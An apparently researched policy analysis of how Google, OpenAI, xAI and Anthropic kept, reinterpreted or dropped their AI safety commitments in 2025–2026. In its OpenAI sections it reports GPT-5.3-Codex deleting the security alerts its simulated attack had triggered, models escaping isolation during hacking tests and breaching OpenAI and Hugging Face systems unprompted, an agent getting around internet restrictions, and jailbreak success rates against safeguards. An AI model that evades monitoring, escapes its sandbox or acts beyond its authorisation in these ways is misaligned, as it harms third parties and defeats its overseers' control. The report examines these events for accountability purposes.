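Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a setting that lets Gemini 3 spend longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test abstract reasoning, up from 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

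That comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because Gemini 3 Pro got its score without the extra thinking time. The previous Deep Think had scored 45.1 percent. The update's 84.6 percent is still nearly double that, and it is hard to define "material" in a way that excludes such a jump.

Gallagher's organisation, The Midas Project, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. When The Midas Project asked again, Google said that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

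The first answer has some support in Google's earlier documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. But in August 2025 Google had given the previous generation of Deep Think its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025).

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) reports that the upgraded Deep Think was the technical foundation for the new model. Gallagher infers that users had spent seven days with an unannounced model while Google cited tests of its predecessor. This is plausible, but only Google knows which model was running.

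Reusing an old evaluation can be sensible. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relied on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, which had not reached any of the company's thresholds for dangerous ability. Flash was the weaker model, so Google had good reason to think it wouldn't reach them either. The same argument fails for an update that makes a model much stronger.

Google's second answer is the one outsiders can't disprove, because the clause requires an evaluation but doesn't require Google to publish it. Google kept its promise if it ran new tests before the launch, even though nobody else could see the results. If it ran none, it broke the promise, but only someone inside the company could prove that.

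The distinction between a setting and a model also matters in law. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantially", so a regulator would have to answer much the same question that The Midas Project asked Google.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The pledge attracted attention because computing power is expensive and every research team at an AI company wants more of it.

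The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never came close to receiving 20 percent.

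This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not do what most people thought it had promised, but much weaker evidence that it broke the promise as written.

The words "to date" limited the promise to 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI did not publish that total. It has since bought far more, so the promised amount would be a small and shrinking share of its computing power. "Secured" is also unclear, because it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

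The four-year period adds another ambiguity. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 (an invented figure). The pledge could mean that alignment researchers would have 20,000 chips for all four years, or for only one of the four, which is a quarter as much computing. OpenAI could also have left most of the computing until the end of the period, in July 2027. On that reading the pledge is not yet due, although the team it was meant for no longer exists.

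OpenAI also did not define which work would count. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is a form of alignment research, and it makes the product better too. A company that counted all such work could reach 20 percent without putting any resources into the problem the team was set up to solve.

OpenAI could easily have made its promise checkable by committing to a number of chip-hours each year, listing the projects that counted, and asking an auditor to confirm the total without publishing it. That would have protected its commercial secrets and shown the shortfall within a year.

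### Which part of each promise gave way?

Each of these promises failed at a different one of the seven parts that make a commitment checkable:

| Promise | What happened | Part that gave way |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: lying below 50% on MASK | Two releases over the limit; limit removed in 2026 | Response, then the rule for amendments |
| Seoul: a framework by February 2025 | Eight of twenty companies missed it | Consequence |
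| Google: report on a model's abilities and risks | Card 22 days after launch | Deadline |
| Google: test again after a material improvement | Disputed | Trigger and observer |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for alignment | Disputed; team dissolved | Measurement and observer |

Precise wording did not make xAI keep its promise, but it put the breach on record. xAI could not deny the 71.9 percent figure, so it argued that the number didn't matter. Google and OpenAI never had to make that argument, because their promises were less precise and critics could not establish that they had missed anything.

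Critics of xAI used only results from tests that the company ran and published itself. If xAI had skipped MASK for its coding model, outsiders could have complained about a missing result but not a failed one. A company that promises to meet a score therefore also needs to promise to publish its score for every release, using the same version of the test.

Publishing results is not enough if nobody reads them. The 63 percent figure for Grok 4 Fast has been in a public document since September 2025, in a table with only three rows. Gallagher's account of xAI's failures covers Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 but omits the Grok 4 Fast figure.

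## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, before judging that any of its models required a pause. The promise had led the company to build protections it might otherwise have neglected, but Anthropic had also loosened many of the details that made the promise checkable. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The old policy might have forced it to pause or slow down then, but the current one doesn't.

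### What the 2023 policy required

In the first version of its RSP, Anthropic set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards a model at that level would need. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because protections for models several generations away were hard to specify.

Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

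Anthropic made two other promises to avoid reaching a threshold unprepared. It would define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It would also evaluate its models at each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to account for improvements made after a model's main training run.

Anthropic suspected from the start that it couldn't meet the highest levels alone. For example, stopping misuse by state-backed attackers might be impossible for a single company. It hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help. The promise to pause was therefore most likely to matter at the levels Anthropic had not yet defined.

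Anthropic has replaced the 2023 text eight times, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a written argument that a model is far enough from each threshold; doubles the three-month testing interval |
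| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds thresholds; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider theft from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause regardless of rivals; adds a roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Rewords the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives Anthropic's oversight trust a say over external reviews |
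| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated research; guarantees fewer employees a full view of Risk Reports |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one on 2 December 2026.

### The lapses of the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed four lapses:

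- It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit.
- It had replaced the placeholder tests of autonomy named in the policy without amending the policy, which was arguably required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- Its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin.

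Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. That is easy to accept for a three-day delay, but harder to accept for the weak testing, which could have made a model seem safer than it was. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, which outsiders would have struggled to find because its testing dates and methods were mostly internal.

Anthropic then changed most of the rules it had failed to follow. Version 2.0 extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to test often rather than well. It also removed the sixfold margin and a requirement to use 1 percent of a model's computing power to draw out its abilities. Anthropic said that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise margin, and that specific methods soon go out of date.

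These are sensible reasons, and version 2.0 was stricter in at least one respect, since it added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development. But violations of the new rules were harder to see. Anyone with the records could tell that a test was three days late, whereas competent people could disagree about whether a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

Version 2.0 also weakened a trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the original policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have needed them automatically. Anthropic changed this trigger to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3.

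### The promise to define the next level

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities don't group neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise specifies when Anthropic must reconsider the thresholds, but Anthropic could keep it without changing any of them.

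The change attracted little notice at first. On its public page of updates, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not the one it replaced. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported the change in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the updates page, a disclosure that mainly reached people willing to compare two versions of a long document.

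The timing matters because Anthropic would probably have had to fulfill the old promise by the time it released Claude Opus 4. This was the first model it put under ASL-3 safeguards, so under the original wording Anthropic should have had tests for ASL-4 ready.

### What ASL-3 made Anthropic build

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It could no longer argue convincingly that its model couldn't significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established that the model could. It has called this a "zone of ambiguity". The if-then commitment worked in this case much as its designers had hoped.

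Anthropic's main new protection was a set of classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with such weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, credits the policy for this. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required resistance to jailbreaks.

Besides building the classifiers, Anthropic needed engineers to run them cheaply inside its products and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. It also had to decide who deserved an exemption and make sure that partners selling access to the models applied the same protections. Karnofsky believes that without a stated company goal, only some departments would have treated this work as urgent, and the protection would have been weak.

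Anthropic also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. According to Karnofsky, the report later influenced ordinary decisions, because staff who wanted to relax a protection knew they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky is less certain about security. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how fast data could leave its network, which would slow down a thief trying to copy the model's weights. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from routine security work that protects against many more threats.

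Anthropic employees disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought a skilled engineer with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought the standard was less demanding. Version 2.2 adopted the weaker interpretation in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3. The company argued that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft. That argument is plausible, but when a company narrows a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders have a reason to doubt its motives.

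The classifiers also had a large gap. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that they had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors, 133 million in all (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap must have opened by September 2025, while version 2.2 was in force. This may not have broken the policy, since version 2.0 had introduced a separate standard, based on access controls and monitoring, for internal use and trusted users. But the episode shows how little outsiders could check, and Anthropic itself had overlooked the gap in its February 2026 risk assessment.

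### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the next thresholds. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of them, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It acknowledged that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so took judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

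Anthropic could easily take precautions here because the safeguard was a written report, but at later thresholds it might have had to stop work. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed a threshold, so the results made a weak case for action by other companies or governments. Governments had moved slowly and now favoured competitiveness over safety. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

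Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders can at least see when a promise has been dropped, but they may keep trusting one that no longer requires anything.

But Anthropic could still pause even if the safeguards were impossible, and the old policy required it to stop if it couldn't protect a dangerous model. The third reason therefore also depends on the claim that stopping alone would do more harm than good. Anthropic makes that claim in the current policy, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

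Anthropic accepts that this situation "has not yet arisen". It removed the promise in anticipation of it, which gave the public time to argue about the change but meant that nobody saw whether the company would keep its word.

### Plans, recommendations and Risk Reports

The current policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at each threshold beside what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers be able to make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends the same protection against a company's own employees, including its chief executive. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, central records of its important AI development work, and AI systems that search those records for threats. It does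 not promise to meet its industry recommendations if other developers do not, though it still makes some promises that depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic gives more detail on the plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals on which it grades itself. The goals are not binding, and Anthropic may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken them just because it can't meet them. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push departments to work together, as the ASL-3 requirement did.

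Anthropic has marked at least three goals as achieved. By April 2026 it had launched its "moonshot" security projects and completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and outsiders can't read an internal report, so the public learns little from either success. Anthropic has since replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

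The third goal was more demanding. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic had to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for successful attacks. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, and completed the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. Unlike many safety goals, this one set a comparison that Anthropic could have failed. But Anthropic judged the result itself, and the standard left room for judgement because it asked whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

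Risk Reports replaced the old requirement to show that a model was below a threshold or had the right safeguards. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, assessing how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. Anyone can check whether a report is on time. The first came with version 3.0, and the second came on 14 August 2026, ten days before the six-month deadline.

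The policy doesn't set a level of risk at which Anthropic must stop. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and how to respond to it. If they want to go ahead mainly because rivals are imposing similar risks, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but also decides what counts as one.

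### Have outsiders been able to check the reports?

External review is meant to limit that discretion, and the early results are encouraging. METR reviewed part of the February report using non-public material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that automated research posed a very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. Anthropic's choice of reviewer suggests that it wanted more than a friendly endorsement.

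Most of this review was voluntary. The policy requires a full external review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the report's redactions stop the public from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review since April 2026, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

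Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contained several unflattering findings. Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, Anthropic also corrected its February rating for chemical and biological weapons because of the classifier gap.

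### Anthropic meets its threshold

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly due in large part to automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

"Doubling" here means making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year. Effective computing power would then grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years' progress in one would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

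Anthropic has had trouble defining this threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either faster progress or more productive researchers. Version 3.1 specified faster progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

That version took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. Anthropic said in the report that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that factor would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year instead of 81. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated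 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom. The news therefore appeared first in a filing where false statements can lead to investor lawsuits, and it is hard to tell whether the RSP or securities law did more to prompt the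 disclosure.

Meeting the threshold puts Anthropic's plans for automated research into effect and can make external review mandatory. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and if it is heavily redacted, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a private version. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications".

Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development, but the consequences could have been much greater. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that people generally understood that version to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to do that within two years except by pausing or slowing down almost as much. Because the thresholds differ, it is uncertain whether Anthropic would have had to stop in November. But it had removed its promise to pause less than nine months before that question would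 have become urgent.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

Karnofsky led the rewrite and defends nearly all of it. His most important argument is that the old promise distorted the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause alone, which would have badly hurt the company and, he thinks, done the public little good. The people assessing its models were therefore under great pressure to conclude that the models lacked dangerous abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

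Anthropic's later conduct gives this some support. Once a bad finding no longer meant a pause, the company raised one risk rating, corrected another and announced that it had met a threshold. But the same events also support its critics, who can point out that the announcement was easier to make because it had so few consequences. Pressure on the people who judge whether a threshold has been met is also a reason to have someone else judge it, and doesn't by itself justify removing the commitment to pause.

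Karnofsky also argues that Anthropic always planned to revise the RSP. He saw the original as a first attempt and says the company had reserved the right to change it, including if rivals didn't make similar promises. In his view, policies like this were meant to encourage better safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and were never likely to produce a long voluntary pause. But he accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

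Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff gave that impression. One says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding and that he should hold the company to account. Others argue that people chose jobs partly because of the promise, and that everyone expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but not to abandon the if-then structure. Karnofsky responds that he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Critics also note his financial interest in Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

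Private conversations are hard to verify, but the published record favours the critics' view that Anthropic had made a firm promise. Version 2.2 described the policy as a public commitment. In the current version, Anthropic writes that the old RSP committed it to making its own models acceptably safe, whatever its rivals did.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic broke the promise while it was in force. It removed the promise openly, using the procedure it had reserved for itself, and explained why. The more serious complaint is that it let people rely on a promise it could cancel before the time came to keep it. Some critics wanted the company to say much more loudly that competition had made the promise untenable, and to campaign for a legally required pause. Its chief executive has since moved partly in that direction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed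 principles for AI legislation and wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

### Can a promise bind someone who may rewrite it?

In US contract law, a promise is "illusory" if the promisor may cancel it at any time. Courts often enforce a promise if the promisor must give notice before cancelling, because the promisor is then bound for at least the notice period. The RSP is not a contract, but the same distinction helps explain what went wrong.

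Anthropic can't rewrite the policy casually. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change, the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text with a record of what changed. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 a year before it appeared. The difficulty of changing the policy, together with the embarrassment of missing a public goal, was enough to get the classifiers built.

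But Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, so an outsider who reads the policy today can't rely on it to govern a model Anthropic releases next month. The promise was weakest at a high threshold, where people most wanted assurance and keeping it would cost the company a great deal.

A notice period would help, and so would a rule that each model stays under the policy in force when its training began. The Federal Trade Commission took a similar approach when it objected to Gateway Learning applying new privacy terms to data collected under the old ones. Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have corrected its mistakes for later models, but it could not have changed the terms for a model that was about to cross a threshold. The drawback is that bad rules would also last longer. Anthropic's teams would have had to keep rushing their three-month evaluations for existing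 models even after everyone agreed that six months would produce better tests.

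## What happened when OpenAI's models crossed its own risk thresholds?

Twice in 2026, OpenAI judged that a new model might have crossed one of its cybersecurity thresholds. It took precautions both times, but arguably fewer than its framework required. In February it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without a kind of safeguard the framework lists for that threshold, and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. In August it slowed work on a stronger model, Astra, although the framework calls for a halt at the top threshold. No threshold required its widest pause, which came in September after an AI agent got around the company's internet restrictions.

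### The thresholds of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework limited the release and development of models based on the risk that remained after safeguards, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. OpenAI measured that risk by rerunning its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), abandoned that method as "flawed". The criticism is fair, because a model that refuses dangerous test questions may still answer them after a jailbreak. But a test score can show that a model is over a limit, while the new requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk depends on someone's judgement.

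The current thresholds describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards. High means the model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means it creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

| Category and level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release |
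| Biology and chemistry, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help | Halt |
| Cybersecurity, High | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for outside release; safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
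| Cybersecurity, Critical | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Halt |
| AI self-improvement, High | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
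| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research | Halt |

A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

If a model reaches any Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than building them, but another clause requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The framework's appendix gives example safeguards and lists security practices only for the High level. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

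The 2025 revision also removed thresholds for some dangers. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", for which it names only potential responses. It split the old category of model autonomy into three and kept thresholds only for self-improvement. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, became a research category. Ten months later, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centred on that ability.

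### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI used three tests to judge whether a model might have reached its High threshold in cybersecurity: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications with real flaws, and attacks on simulated company networks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. In one scenario, it found a key in a log file and used it to delete the security alerts its attack had set off.

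OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks had no defenders as capable as those of a well-protected company. Irregular, a security company, gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI still concluded that it couldn't rule out High, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky had recommended this kind of buffer.

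The safeguards against misuse included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and checking the identities of people who often used the riskier functions. These safeguards had clear weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed a jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on 78 percent of the forbidden requests in a test set when allowed 200 attempts at each. Testers working for OpenAI found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they were given.

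OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it would monitor people who got past the refusals and could ban them. That judgment may be right, but the framework sets no minimum level of performance for safeguards, so a critic couldn't use the jailbreaks to prove that OpenAI had breached it.

### The dispute over two columns

OpenAI had put the safeguards against misuse in place, but critics objected that it had not added the safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own initiative.

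In the safeguards column of its framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of any model at High in cybersecurity, with no exception for models with limited autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. There OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass its technical controls could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

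OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI also disclosed there that its monitoring of internal use checked the model's actions only after they had happened. This was not good enough for a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient. Whether OpenAI had kept its promise therefore depended largely on whether the condition in the risk column also applied to the safeguards column.

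OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the text. The risk column gives the reason for the safeguards, so a reader could reasonably conclude that they are unnecessary where that risk is absent. The framework's entry for long-range autonomy also mentions a "misalignment" safeguards report, which suggests that OpenAI had autonomous models in mind.

However, the appendix cited in the safeguards column supports the critics. It lists several claims OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations of long-range autonomy. If showing a lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement, it is odd to treat that lack as an exemption from it. OpenAI would have had to demonstrate the lack of autonomy, but it acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy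 and relied on substitutes.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the network tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that the model's skill at sabotage might "reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". But Apollo had used short tasks in a simplified setting, and it found little sign that the model tended to deceive people. Irregular's results also gave OpenAI some reason to doubt that the model could carry out a complex attack alone.

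### The complaint under California's law

The Midas Project alleged that the release had violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance document, so the group based its complaint on the Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported the allegations and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

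The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It said substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

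Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the requirement "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The point about timing is hard to answer. If OpenAI had moved the condition about autonomy into the safeguards column a week before the release, critics could have accused it of weakening its promise but not of breaking it. Instead, OpenAI interpreted its own promise on the day of the release, when one interpretation would have put it in breach.

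The office of California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the complaint.

A similar complaint would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI's compliance document attaches no set safeguards to its risk tiers. The document also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released to outsiders, and covers internal use only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model will get around human oversight.

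### Astra and the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI faced two problems at once. The first was a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models escaped their isolation controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. No one had instructed them to target the company, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

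The second problem was Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the breach. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Astra having Critical cyber ability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

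The model was publicly available less than four weeks later:

| Date | What OpenAI announced or did | What it was still holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out Critical | Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week training pause and a plan to rewrite the framework | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run; many Astra workloads |
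| 28 August | Restarted the large run | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards sufficient | Some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Full access to its advanced cyber abilities |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It makes models more capable, but it can also give them access to tools and networks before OpenAI has finished their safety training.

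OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the company's finding. Astra built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. In another test, it found and used two zero-day flaws, which OpenAI then began reporting to the software's maintainers. This evidence was strong, but the finding was still a judgement because the threshold refers to "many" protected systems without specifying how many.

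### Did the threshold cause the pause?

OpenAI gave different accounts of its two-week training pause. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, linked the company's general slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and Astra. OpenAI told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its infrastructure.

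The dates also suggest that the incident was the main cause of the two-week pause. On 18 August OpenAI described the pause in the past tense. If it was over by then, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI had also halted runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume.

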